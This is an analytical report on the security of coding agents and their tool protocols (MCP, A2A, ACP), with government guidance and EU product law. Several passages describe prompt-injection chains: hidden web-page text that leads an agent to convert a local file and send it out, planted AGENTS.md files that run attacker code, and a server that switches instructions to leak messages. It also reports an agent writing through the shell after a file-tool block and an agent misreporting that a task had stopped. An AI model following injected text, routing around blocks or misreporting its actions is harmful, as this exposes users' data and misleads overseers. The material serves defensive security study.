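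### 116 mechanisms from operating systems

Operating systems had to deal with untrusted programs long before agents did. In October 2026, Li and colleagues examined how much of that experience had carried over to coding agents. They argue that a coding agent already does the work of an operating system, since it starts processes, manages files, loads extensions and keeps information between sessions.

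The researchers took 116 mechanisms, in 19 groups, from standard textbooks on operating systems. They then looked for a counterpart to each one in agents' documentation, source code and the research literature. Starting from textbooks was a good choice because a list built from known attacks on agents would have left out any protection whose absence nobody had yet exploited.

Each mechanism received one of five verdicts: isomorphic, degraded, missing, mutated or novel. "Isomorphic" means the agent has a true equivalent. "Degraded" means the function exists, but its protection depends on the model behaving well or on a check that can be bypassed by another route. Of the 116 mechanisms, only 11 were isomorphic and 65 (56%) were missing. Most of the missing ones were protections, such as separate privilege levels, resource limits and an audit log that the audited program can't alter.

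The study separates real protections from apparent ones using an old standard for access control, which requires a check to be impossible to bypass, safe from tampering and simple enough to verify. Rules written into a model's prompt meet none of these conditions.

Documentation often doesn't make clear whether a limit is enforced in code or only requested in the prompt, so Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, covering 25 mechanisms. The results matched the original verdicts for 16 mechanisms and made the verdicts for seven more precise. The other two verdicts improved slightly, from "missing" to "degraded".

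In one experiment, access checks applied to individual tools rather than the whole process, so when the file tool blocked a write, the agent could still write the file through the shell. Claude Code's documentation describes the reverse problem, in which a rule that stops sandboxed commands from reading a file doesn't stop the built-in file reader. Anthropic does merge file restrictions from both sets of rules when it configures the sandbox, which should prevent the shell workaround for users who turn the sandbox on.

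Control over running programs was also weak. An agent could report that it had stopped a task while the process kept running. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a job, inherited all of their parent agent's permissions, so a deployer who gave the main agent access to a folder of contracts also gave it to every sub-agent.

The headline count of missing mechanisms gives a missing limit on memory use the same weight as a missing barrier between trusted and untrusted code. Of the 116 verdicts, 91 are based on documents and source code, without an experiment. Li and colleagues left the model itself out of the comparison. They also tested whether a boundary holds, not how often an attack succeeds, so not every one of the 65 missing mechanisms gives the converter a way to reach the tax records.

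A sandbox around the whole agent also did not change any verdict, because the study concerns protections inside the agent. That scope is reasonable, but it makes the title sound more alarming than the evidence justifies for some products. Ring 0 is the processor mode reserved for the core of an operating system. An agent normally has the rights of the user's account, which are considerable but more limited. The claim that whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority fits Claude Code with its sandbox off. It fits Codex's default settings less well, because they restrict what commands can write and block their network access.

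### An instruction file in the downloads folder

Agents also read instructions from the folder they start in. Developers use a file, often called AGENTS.md, to tell an agent how a project works. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported such a file in the downloads folder of a customer's computer. It looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained an instruction to install a known malicious package. Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, says it blocked the installation before any code ran.

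In the company's own tests, the file led Codex to run the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts, according to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026). The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, and accounts differ on what it made the agent do in about half of the tests. David reports that the agent leaked a login token, whereas *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (VPNLab.io, 2026) reports that it ran the attacker's code. Because the two agents faced different files with different aims, the figures don't show how much safer one is than the other.

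The tests prove that a planted file can steer both agents, but they are weaker evidence of an attack from the web. Forever Security showed that a website can save a file to the downloads folder without a click, but it couldn't establish how the customer's file had arrived. The company also says the attack works without anyone making a mistake, though David notes that somebody still has to start an agent in that folder. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers do this, but elsewhere in the same report it makes the much weaker claim that half of the companies it measured had employees running these assistants at all.

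Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the research, VPNLab.io reports, but both advise people to start agents in a project's own folder. Forever Security writes that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed, and it tells security leaders that the risk is "yours to manage". Both the vendors' general advice and the researchers' conclusion leave users and their employers to manage the risk.

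Hosts bear more responsibility than that suggests. OpenAI has Codex recommend read-only access in folders without version control, which would include most downloads folders. Even with wider access, the default settings require approval before Codex edits files outside the workspace or uses the network. The success rate for Codex must therefore depend partly on which settings were active and how anyone answered the approval prompts. A host can also detect that it has started in a downloads folder, so it could ignore instruction files there until the user had looked at them, while keeping the feature everywhere else.

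### A firm rule for web pages, a softer one for programs

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers took a stricter approach to third-party code in MCP Apps, an extension included in the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026. The extension lets a server send an interactive page, such as a form or a chart, for the host to display in the conversation. The host shows the page inside a sandboxed frame, a browser feature that isolates embedded content from the surrounding page.

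SEP-1865, the proposal that introduced MCP Apps in November 2025, requires all such content to appear in a sandboxed frame with restricted permissions. Since the host displays the content, this duty falls on the host. A second rule explicitly requires hosts to control which outside domains the page can contact, using a list that the server declares, and to block outside connections if the server declares none. Supporting MCP Apps is optional, but hosts that do so take on these duties.

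Before a one-click installation of a local server, the client MUST show the launch command, but sandboxing the server is only a SHOULD. Suppose the converter runs locally and sends the host a progress chart. The chart's code has to stay in its frame, where it can't open the user's files, but the program that produced the chart may run without a sandbox, in which case it can open every file the user can.

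The difference has practical causes. Browsers have isolated embedded pages for years, so a host's developer can use a mature mechanism that works much the same way everywhere. Many local servers exist to read the user's disk, which a chart doesn't need to do. Operating systems confine programs in different ways, and a strict rule could break servers that people already use.

But the second rule for MCP Apps doesn't depend on browsers. The server declares the access it needs, and the host denies the rest. A local server could also declare the folders and network addresses it needs, much as grith proposed for skills, even if hosts had to use different tools to enforce this.

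The same revision removed session tracking from the protocol, which is why Kale complains that companies now have more to enforce at their own endpoints. A company that runs a remote server can rely on a compliant host to confine the pages the server sends, but the company itself must check that each request to its endpoint comes from someone authorized to make it.

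## Connected tools: finding controls that nobody owns

Sandboxes, malware scans and marketplace reviews mostly deal with one program at a time. But an agent usually has several tools connected at once, and it can use one tool's output to decide what to do with another. Two programs that each work as intended can therefore cause harm together, and it may be unclear who should have prevented it.

### A web page, a local file and the agent between them

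In July 2025, researchers at the security company Snyk published a demonstration of this problem, *Prompt Injection Meets MCP*. They set up an agent in LibreChat, an open-source chat application, with OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini model and two MCP servers. One was Anthropic's Fetch server, which retrieves web pages. The other was markdownify-mcp, a community project that converts web pages and local files into Markdown, a simple text format.

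The user asked the agent to fetch a page that the researchers controlled. Along with the visible text, the model received a hidden paragraph that contained instructions to convert a local file, attach its contents to a web address and fetch that address, all without asking the user. The agent complied, which sent the file's contents to the researchers' server.

The demonstration shows that such a chain can work, but it doesn't establish how often it would. It used GPT-4o mini, an old model, and a newer one might have ignored the hidden paragraph. Snyk itself says it is an open question whether MCP servers will become a hotspot for these attacks.

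Snyk had also found two ordinary flaws in markdownify-mcp. The server would read any file its process could open and fetch any address, including those inside a private network. Snyk reported both on 6 May 2025 and the next day supplied fixes, which the project merged.

Fixing those flaws makes the server safer, but it can still cause harm when combined with another server. Suppose the user pairs the file converter from the earlier example with a server that fetches web pages. A strict sandbox confines the converter to the folder of old documents and blocks its network access. A hidden instruction in a web page could still lead the agent to convert a contract from that folder and send the text out through the web-fetching server, without either server exceeding its limits.

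### Why every step looks valid

The table follows Snyk's demonstration from the point of view of the component that carries out each step.

| Step | Component | Why it looks valid |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the page | Fetch server | The user asked for it |
| Give the page's text to the model | Host | Hosts normally return tool results to the model |
| Convert a local file | markdownify-mcp | Converting files is its purpose |
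| Fetch an address with the file's contents attached | Fetch server | Fetching addresses is its purpose |

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this case as their running example in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*. In their account, the missing rule is roughly that text from the network must not authorise an agent to read a local file and send the result elsewhere. They then look for the component that should apply this rule. The Fetch server handles network access but has no record of where the data in an address came from. The Markdown server handles conversion but has no information about why the agent requested the file. The host selects the tools, and the user interface may show a consent prompt.

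The host is the obvious candidate to apply this rule because it sees the whole sequence, but Zheng and colleagues found no clause in MCP that assigns the rule to it. The rule is also hard to apply. The user's request, the web page and every earlier result sit together in the model's context, so the host can't easily tell which of them led to a particular call. The host could block all file reads after fetching a web page, but then the user couldn't ask the agent to compare a contract with a template from a website.

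Asking the user for approval would help only if the prompt made the connection clear. In a separate Snyk demonstration, the code editor Cursor asked the user to approve a command that a hidden instruction had altered. The command began with what the user had requested, and Snyk expects most people would have approved it without thinking.

Snyk advises deployers to treat MCP servers as untrusted third-party code, test them for familiar flaws and isolate them. Zheng and colleagues agree that this limits the damage from any one server, but point out that it doesn't address dangerous routes across two servers that both work correctly. Invariant Labs, Snyk's research division, calls these routes "toxic flows" and has previewed a way to detect them in its scanning tool, MCP-scan. A scanner can warn a deployer about a risky set of tools, but it can't determine which party should have made the set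 safe.

### From a protocol's text to a failed test

Zheng and colleagues built a method called AgentThread to find missing rules of this kind and record who is responsible for them. The researchers work at Dartmouth College, the University of California, Riverside, the security company Palo Alto Networks and Meta. In June 2026, they reported results for MCP and four other protocols:

- The Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) lets agents delegate tasks to one another.
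- The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) lets agents verify each other's identity across a network.
- The Agent Communication Protocol, or ACP-Cap in the researchers' shorthand, manages agents over their life cycle.
- The Agent Client Protocol, or ACP-Client, connects code editors to coding agents.

The researchers start by manually gathering and ranking each protocol's specification, schemas, examples and reference code. Formal requirements take priority over sample code when the two disagree.

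Software then helps them extract every clause that affects safety or authority. Each clause's record links to its source and lists the party it binds and its strength (must, should, may or not specified). A validator guards against invented requirements by rejecting any clause whose text doesn't appear in the source document. The MCP documents yielded 37 clauses.

Zheng and colleagues classify each failure by the strength of the relevant protocol clause. They count a broken "must" as a protocol violation and an ignored "should" as an unmet recommendation. When the protocol has no relevant clause, they call the failure a design gap, because only their own checks require the safeguard. These labels address the complaint that researchers could invent a strict rule and then accuse a protocol of breaking it.

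AgentThread next compiles the clauses into a model written in TLA+, a mathematical language that describes a system as states and the steps between them. A state might record which sessions are open, which credentials work and what text the agent has read. The model distinguishes three kinds of step: those the protocol allows, accidents such as an expiring credential, and moves by an attacker. If a clause is ambiguous, the model includes every plausible reading.

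A program called TLC then searches the model for unsafe sequences. The researchers write each safety property as an invariant, a statement that must hold in every state the system can reach. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, a forerunner of the method, give this invariant for A2A:

delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A]

The invariant requires any powers that agent A passes to agent B to be a subset of those A originally had. TLC explores the possible steps and returns the shortest sequence that breaks the invariant. For A2A, it found a sequence in which an agent receives a power through delegation and an attacker's step then passes on more than the agent was originally granted. A2A doesn't limit the scope of delegation, so Zheng and colleagues class this as a design gap.

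For MCP, TLC found an unsafe sequence that can occur without an attacker. A session opens and closes, but the credential it used stays valid indefinitely. Zheng and colleagues count this as an unmet recommendation, because the MCP specification only recommends limiting a credential's lifetime.

An unsafe sequence in a model may be impossible in real software, so AgentThread replays the sequence in the real software where it can. The researchers write adapters by hand to turn each step into a call to the real SDK, and the same invariant is checked after every call. Replay can weaken a finding. For example, one of MCP's session failures appeared in the model, but the HTTP layer compensated for the missing protection in the running software.

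When replay isn't possible, the researchers inspect the source code for a missing function or field. This can show that an SDK has no built-in mechanism for a safeguard, but not what an application built on that SDK does.

### A record with a space for the owner

AgentThread also produces a responsibility record for each control. The record links the clause and its strength to the party the specification names and the enforcement the researchers observed. Zheng and colleagues print a sample record for the Snyk case.

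| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Control | MCP-L5-composition-accountability | An accountability control for combined MCP tools |
| Specification clause | MCP-C-tool-results | The MCP text about what tools return |
| Strength | Not specified | The text contains no must, should or may for this control |
| Policy | "content cannot authorize file reads or egress" | The missing rule; egress means data leaving the machine |
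| SDK enforcement | Absent | The SDK has no mechanism that applies the rule |
| Owner type | Composition-orphan | The control belongs to the combination, and no protocol assigns it |
| Evidence | Behavioural and source | The researchers relied on running software and on its code |

A companion record for the step in which the agent reads a local file lists the host as the actor and classes the step as ordinary protocol behaviour. So the host performs the action that the rule would restrict, but it doesn't own the rule. The researchers' description of the format includes an entry for a responsible party, but the sample omits it, presumably because the specification named nobody who could be listed there.

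Zheng and colleagues sort gaps into five types. Their results make clear what enforcement and composition-orphan gaps are. They name the other three without defining them, so the table gives the most natural reading of each of those names.

| Gap type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Enforcement | The specification assigns the duty, but the SDK provides no mechanism for it |
| Composition-orphan | The duty arises where components meet, and no protocol assigns it |
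| Ownership | Probably, no party has the duty |
| Split-duty | Probably, several parties each have part of the duty and nobody has all of it |
| Scope | Probably, a safeguard exists but covers less than the risk |

Enforcement gaps and composition-orphan gaps are both responsibility gaps, but they need different fixes. An SDK's developers can close an enforcement gap by writing code. In a composition-orphan gap, nobody owns the control, so someone first has to take responsibility for it.

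### What the checks found in single protocols

Zheng and colleagues had eleven checks for each of the five protocols, or 55 in total. In ten cases, the check didn't apply or they didn't run it. The other 45 produced 10 passes and 35 findings, where a finding means that the protocol failed the check. Tests of real software confirmed 12 of the findings. The other 23 concern only the specification or the model built from it.

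The researchers also ran 80 implementation tests: 64 on SDKs, nine on combined protocols and seven on official MCP reference servers. Some tests showed a safeguard working, as with ANP's identity checks, so the total isn't a count of vulnerabilities.

The clearest protocol violation is in the handling of text that tools return. Under the MCP specification, servers "MUST sanitize tool outputs", which means removing harmful content, but the reference SDK does not do this, and five sample injections passed through it unchanged. In tests, the reference servers, which are finished servers from MCP's own project, also let every sample injection through. This weakens the defence that the clause binds only servers and that a server's developer might add the sanitization separately.

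How a server would comply is less clear. A server can remove a malicious script from a web page fairly reliably, but an injected instruction is ordinary text. A Fetch server that deleted every sentence resembling an instruction would also delete the steps in recipes and software manuals. The clause has an owner and the strongest possible wording, but nobody knows how to comply with it fully.

Zheng and colleagues consider a file-access failure in ACP-Client the most severe result for a single protocol. The protocol doesn't limit where an agent can write files, and it makes asking for permission optional (a "may"). According to Zheng and Zhang, the code editor Zed, JetBrains' programming tools, Claude Code and Codex all use ACP-Client. An editor can still add its own restrictions, so these products don't necessarily all let an agent write anywhere.

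ANP shows that good security in one area doesn't carry over to others. It has the strongest built-in protections in the study, including verified identities and end-to-end encryption, but it failed the checks on consent, audit records and revoking credentials.

### What failed when protocols met

To study combinations, the researchers joined two protocol models through a *bridge*, the component that carries information from one to the other, such as a host, a relay or a program that coordinates several agents. They listed what each bridge may read, change or pass on, so that they could trace an unsafe sequence to the bridge's powers that made it possible.

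They built eight combined models and tested 43 security rules, which they call obligations. TLC found a violation for 30 of them.

| Combination | Rules tested | Rules broken | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP with A2A | 9 | 7 | The bridge leads an agent to gain more authority than its grant allowed |
| MCP servers in a chain | 7 | 5 | Injected text passes along the chain |
| MCP with ACP-Cap | 4 | 3 | A request avoids one protocol's consent step by going through the other |
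| A2A with ACP-Cap | 5 | 3 | The protocols handle authority in incompatible ways |
| Separate A2A systems | 4 | 2 | Authority grows as it passes between systems |
| MCP with ACP-Client | 6 | 4 | Injected text leads to an action on the user's machine |
| ANP with MCP | 4 | 3 | A sender with a verified identity delivers unsafe content |
| ANP with A2A | 4 | 3 | Verified identity doesn't limit what agents delegate |

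A weakness in MCP and a weakness in A2A can combine to create a third. MCP software lets injected text through, and A2A has no limit on delegation. In the combined model, text from an MCP tool enters a program that coordinates several A2A agents, and one of them ends up with more authority than it should have. Neither protocol keeps a complete record because neither audit log covers the bridge between them, so an investigator would find a normal tool result in one log and a normal delegation in the other.

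Most of this evidence comes from models. Zheng and colleagues tested only two of the eight combinations, chains of MCP servers and MCP with ACP-Client. For MCP with ACP-Client, four of the five tests inspected code and one confirmed an injection in running software. They reasonably left pairs without a bridge in real use as models, so some of the 30 failures describe software that may not exist yet.

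### Why no protocol owns the combination

The researchers wrote 35 responsibility records for four of the protocols, leaving out ACP-Cap because its project is archived. There are also 35 findings, but the match is a coincidence. Of the 32 gaps in the records, 18 are enforcement gaps, in which the specification assigns a duty but the SDK has no mechanism to carry it out. The other 14 belong to the remaining four types.

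ANP's check of an agent's identity was the only security control that had both an owner and working enforcement. The other controls that worked dealt with message formats or session handling.

No protocol assigned responsibility for the bridge in any combination, whether it linked a chain of MCP servers, coordinated A2A agents or gave an ACP-Client agent access to MCP tools. Research had a similar gap. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) observes that analysts had studied MCP and A2A in isolation, which made it hard to reason about their use together.

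A protocol's designers could fairly reply that they can't write rules for every other protocol that someone might connect to theirs. A2A's maintainers don't control what an MCP server returns, and a rule about it in their specification could be out of date within months. This defence is weaker for Snyk's demonstration, because both servers used MCP. MCP's basic design lets a host connect to several servers, so its maintainers didn't need to predict another project's decisions to see that one server's output could influence how another is used.

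A product can also include a control that no specification assigns to anyone. AgentThread examined specifications, SDKs and reference servers, but not commercial hosts. Codex's reviewer agent, for example, might stop a chain like Snyk's when one of the steps needs approval. OpenAI would then provide a protection that no protocol requires, and a user who moved the same tools to another host could lose it without noticing.

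### How much the counts depend on the checks

Zheng and colleagues chose the checks themselves, and the totals depend on that choice. In March 2026, Zheng and Zhang reported 33 findings from a similar set of eleven checks on five protocols, and violations of 20 out of 21 rules for combinations. By June, the failure rate for combinations had dropped from 95% to 70%. The researchers had built more models and written different rules, 12 of which test whether the bridge itself behaves properly, so the drop is not evidence that the protocols became safer. They also ran 40 checks on whether the combined models were sound, all of which passed, and rightly left these out of the 43.

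The models are small. The one for MCP has three sessions, three tools and eight messages, and the search stops after 12 operations. This is enough to show that a failure is possible, since Snyk's chain needed only two servers and a few calls, but a rule that holds throughout the search could still fail in a larger system. The researchers also combined only two protocols at a time, because a third would make the search much bigger and make it harder to tell which bridge caused a failure. A company's agent might combine three, by using MCP tools, delegating to A2A agents and running inside an editor that uses ACP-Client.

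The models also leave out the inner workings of the language model. They include the possibility that injected text will steer an agent, but not how likely this is.

Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. The overview of the 55 pairs lists all of ACP-Client's findings as concerning the specification only, but the summary of implementation tests also counts five of them as failures in the software, along with a sixth check that the overview leaves blank. The two tables differ in the same way on ANP's results for consent and audit records. If the test summary is right, tests confirmed 19 of the 35 findings, not 12. The table of search results lists 24 violations for the five single protocols, so some findings apparently come from reading the specification and not from an unsafe sequence that TLC found.

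Zheng and colleagues studied the November 2025 MCP specification and version 1.26.0 of its Python SDK, both of which predate the July 2026 revision. That revision removed session tracking, so the finding about credentials that outlive a closed session would need a new analysis.

The researchers warn against reading any of the figures as estimates of prevalence. A failure rate of 70% across 43 rules doesn't mean that 70% of agents with several tools are vulnerable, because nobody sampled the agents people actually use. The ownership results depend less on such sampling, because they record whether the text of a specification assigns a duty. Anyone who doubts a record can follow its link to the clause.

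### How the records compare with OSCAL

Zheng and colleagues describe their responsibility records as an extension, in spirit, of NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). Organisations have traditionally documented their safeguards on paper or in formats that only one product can read. The draft white paper *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL* (Iorga and Nguyen, 2025) compares OSCAL to the standard shipping container because OSCAL puts security information into a common format that different tools can process.

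According to NIST's *Layers and Models*, a control must appear in a catalogue before any other OSCAL document can use it. An organisation selects the controls that apply to its system and describes how it implements them, and an assessor records whether they work. AgentThread derives its controls from the protocol's text and the researchers' checks, so a clause missing from the protocol can still lead to a record. If an organisation's catalogue had no rule about web pages and local files, its OSCAL documents could be complete and still omit Snyk's chain.

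OSCAL has a way to pass duties between organisations. Ruf (2020), in *Leveraged Authorizations and Customer Responsibilities*, gives the example of online services that run on a cloud provider's infrastructure. The provider lists the protections its customers can inherit and the duties they must carry out themselves. Each customer then records how it meets those duties and links each record to the provider's entry. An assessor can compare the two documents to find any duty the customer hasn't addressed.

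This arrangement suits systems stacked on top of one another. Ruf excludes external services and connections between separate systems from it, although OSCAL can describe them in other ways. Snyk's two servers ran side by side and neither depended on the other, so neither had a customer to pass the duty to.

Assigning a duty to a role doesn't guarantee that anyone is responsible for it. NIST's *System Security Plan Model v1.2.3 XML Format Index* allows an entry to name a role without identifying any person or organisation that fills it. Iorga and Nguyen report that NIST and its partners were still developing a separate model for shared responsibility in December 2025.

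### Why nobody receives the bug report

A researcher who finds a flaw in one program can usually report it to that program's maintainer. This worked for the two flaws in markdownify-mcp, which each received a CVE number and a fix. Snyk's list of disclosures has no entry for the chain as a whole, even though the chain was the more general problem.

Zheng and colleagues explain why such reports tend to fail. Security teams expect a demonstration they can reproduce, evidence of harm and a fix they can make. An attack through several tools takes many steps across different products, and each team may see only its own software working as intended. OX Security knew which project to contact in the STDIO dispute, but a researcher reporting Snyk's chain could write to Anthropic about the Fetch server, to markdownify-mcp's maintainer and to LibreChat, and each could accurately reply that the remaining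 problem lay elsewhere.

The strength of the relevant clause also affects how a researcher can report a problem. Zheng and Zhang note that a researcher can report a broken "must" as a failure to comply with the standard. If the specification has no clause, they suggest framing the report as a feature request or a contribution to the specification. This would apply to the sample record for Snyk's chain, which lists the strength as "not specified". Maintainers are normally under some pressure to respond to a vulnerability report, but they can leave a feature request open for years.

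Even a flaw in a single server can be hard to rate. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes how Anthropic's MCP server for Slack left link previews switched on when it posted messages. An attacker could use prompt injection to make an agent post a link that leaked private information. The advisory calls the severity potentially high if the agent has access to private data and processes untrusted content. Those conditions depend on what else the deployer has connected, so the server's maintainer can't tell whether a given agent meets them. The deployer can find out, but may not be able to change the server.

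## Government guidance and product law

A government can assign responsibility for a safeguard when a protocol's designers have not. In spring 2026, security agencies from five countries published advice on agents and their tools. The European Union relies instead on two laws on software products. It adopted both in October 2024, a month before Anthropic released MCP, so neither mentions tool servers or skills.

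### What the NSA says MCP leaves open

The NSA (2026) released its guide to MCP on 20 May. The guide describes the protocol's "flexible and underspecified design", which gave developers freedom but made it unclear how to use MCP safely.

The NSA found this problem in several controls. Developers decide whether to link a session to an identified user, and many leave out authentication. Those who include it often don't distinguish between permission to read data and permission to delete it. The MCP specification has only basic guidance on logging, so many implementations record little or nothing. Some implementations also have no way to turn a user's approvals into fixed rules. The specification's July 2026 revision changed how MCP handles sessions, so the details about sessions in the NSA's guide may be out of date.

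Whoever builds the system also has to handle isolation. The NSA gives the example of a server that reports the weather for a location. A developer might deploy it without restrictions because weather data is harmless, then later reuse it to process sensitive data about people at that location. MCP has no built-in way to keep the two uses apart.

The NSA also describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that already used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server first offered a harmless instruction, then switched to a harmful one after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's messages without notice or approval.

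### What the NSA asks of each party

The NSA writes for organisations that use MCP in production or for high-stakes work, and its formal remit is US national security systems and defence contractors. Most of its recommendations are therefore tasks for a deployer with a security team. It advises deployers to choose maintained servers, give them the strictest code review available and keep an inventory of what they run. It also advises them to log every call with its exact parameters, filter outgoing connections and scan their networks for unauthorised MCP servers.

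The NSA also advises organisations to divide their systems into trust zones. Tools that handle public data, such as weather reports, would be in one zone, and tools that read health records would be in another with tighter access. Each tool's output counts as untrusted input to the next, even if somebody has vetted the first tool. This advice suits chains like the one Snyk demonstrated. But the NSA warns that security proxies that inspect MCP traffic are still immature, so a deployer can't solve the problem just by buying one.

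On sandboxing, the NSA recommends treating every tool that runs through MCP as potentially high-risk. It names isolation features built into Windows and Linux, and says a server should have no access to files or internal networks it doesn't need. The technical advice is clear, but the NSA doesn't say who should set up the sandbox. An organisation can do it without the server author's help, but a home user who installs a file converter is unlikely to configure Linux security modules.

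The NSA wants developers to check each tool's inputs against a defined format and the context in which the tool will use them. It also wants them to block or restrict parameters that may have come from a user before passing them to another component. In OX Security's research, several products sent a website visitor's launch settings straight to the SDK, which a developer following that second rule would not have allowed.

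The NSA's guide gives deployers a long list of tasks but has no such list for the protocol's authors. It calls for clearer specifications and better validation tools, and says the necessary changes start with the design of the protocol, but it doesn't propose wording for any clause. It concludes that MCP's security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". That is a fair description, and the tasks for deployers do little to reduce this dependence.

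### The joint guidance on accountability and third-party tools

The NSA had already helped to write the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), together with the US cyber security agency, CISA, and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and Britain. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

The guide explains why it can be hard to establish who caused an error. In one scenario, several agents work together to approve payments, and one payment is wrong. Investigators struggle to find the faulty component or design choice because each agent made a small decision within its own limits and the logs are scattered. Tools make this harder because they may act outside the part of the system that the operator monitors.

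The agencies recommend that organisations "define legal accountability and risk ownership for agentic AI systems in policies". They also want responsibility for errors clearly assigned, but don't suggest to whom. Agencies from five countries with different laws could hardly have named one party. An internal policy can still help, because an employee who owns a risk has a reason to ask whether the sandbox is on, but the policy can't oblige a volunteer in another country to fix a bug.

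The advice on third-party tools is more specific. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners direct it mainly at developers and vendors, who should:

- check that components come from trusted sources and are up to date
- keep a registry of the components they use
- restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and regularly verify that these are secure.

An appendix sets a stricter standard, under which an organisation includes only components that the system's owner fully understands and whose risks the owner accepts. Few organisations could meet it for a package that depends on hundreds of others.

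The agencies also want a person to approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. For now, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. People have already gone beyond that advice, since the NSA's own guide mentions them using MCP to query health records.

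### Manufacturers' duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

Both guides are voluntary, but the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is binding. It applies to hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU, if the product connects to a device or network. A manufacturer is anyone who develops such a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Most of the duties begin on 11 December 2027.

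Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, including free open-source components whose developers have no duties under the Act. Depending on the risk, this could mean checking a component's update history, looking for known vulnerabilities or running extra tests. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the maintainer, address it in its own product and share any fix it has written. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout the support period, normally at least five years. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

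A company that builds a stranger's file converter into its agent therefore can't dismiss a security problem as the stranger's responsibility alone. But according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of non-binding guidance that the European Commission adopted in July, the company doesn't become responsible for the component's own compliance with the Act, though its product as a whole still has to comply.

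This scheme is hard to apply to agents because they often acquire tools after the sale. The Act's preamble describes due diligence on components that a manufacturer integrates "during the design and development phase". If a user adds a server a year later, the manufacturer can argue that it didn't integrate that server.

That argument would not settle the matter, because manufacturers must also assess the risks of a product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use, and many agents are designed to load other people's tools. According to Orrick, the Commission doesn't let manufacturers measure these risks against their own risk tolerance or costs. If they can't otherwise reduce a risk enough, they may have to change the product's design or remove a function. A company that sells an agent would probably have to plan for dangerous tools in general, even if it had no duty to vet each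 one.

European Union law requires products to have a secure default configuration, a limited attack surface and mechanisms that reduce the impact of an incident, where the risk assessment shows these are relevant. It doesn't specifically require a sandbox. A regulator could reasonably ask whether an agent that ships with its sandbox off, as Claude Code does, has a secure default configuration. The manufacturer could reply that permission prompts provide enough protection. European technical standards may eventually help settle such disputes, because the Cyber Resilience Act presumes that a product complies if it follows an officially recognised standard.

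The Act could also change how companies announce fixes. Once a security update is available, a manufacturer must publish information about the vulnerability, including its severity and how users can protect themselves. In justified cases, it may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. It may be hard to say whether this exception would cover Anthropic's silence about its Plugin4Shell fix while other agents remained vulnerable, since the exception concerns the manufacturer's own users.

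### Volunteers, open-source stewards and catalogues

Many tool servers and skills are free and open-source, and the Act largely exempts the people who write them. The manufacturer's duties don't apply to software that its developer doesn't monetise. Someone who contributes code to a project under another person's control has no duties either.

Accepting donations can affect whether a developer is exempt. Under the Act's preamble, donations that exceed a product's costs may be a sign of commercial activity, unless the developer doesn't intend to make a profit. Orrick reports that the Commission takes a more generous view, under which a donation link doesn't by itself show an intention to make a profit, even if the donations exceed the costs. This changes if users effectively have to donate to get the software. An individual who sells a paid version is a manufacturer for that version, but can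 also offer a free one without taking on duties for it.

The European Union created lighter rules for *open-source software stewards*. These are organisations, such as some foundations, that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities. It can't be fined under the Act.

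The Linux Foundation, which now hosts MCP, may well be a steward for the official SDKs, and the project already has a security policy. But the Act regulates software, not documents such as a protocol specification, so a steward could meet its duties while the specification still only recommended a sandbox for local servers.

Catalogues have few duties unless they operate commercially. Hosting software in an open repository or package manager doesn't by itself count as supplying it on the market. A marketplace that supplies products commercially can be a distributor. Distributors must check for the CE marking, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules, and must stop supplying a product if they have reason to believe it doesn't comply. The MCP Registry is a free listing and seems well outside the distributor category.

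Orrick notes that the Act normally doesn't cover software that users access on someone else's computer. An exception is remote processing that a product cannot work without and that its manufacturer designed or took responsibility for. A remote tool server run by an unrelated third party would therefore usually be exempt, even if an agent sent it the user's files.

### Reporting duties since September 2026

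Part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those in products sold before that date. They report through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, which describes it in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

The European Commission's web page *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the timetable for reporting exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, and within a month of the fuller notification for a severe incident. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

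A vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration would not meet this test, so many of the flaws in agent tools that became public in 2026 would not have triggered a report on that ground. The definition of a severe incident is broader and includes an incident that has led, or could lead, to malicious code running on a user's systems.

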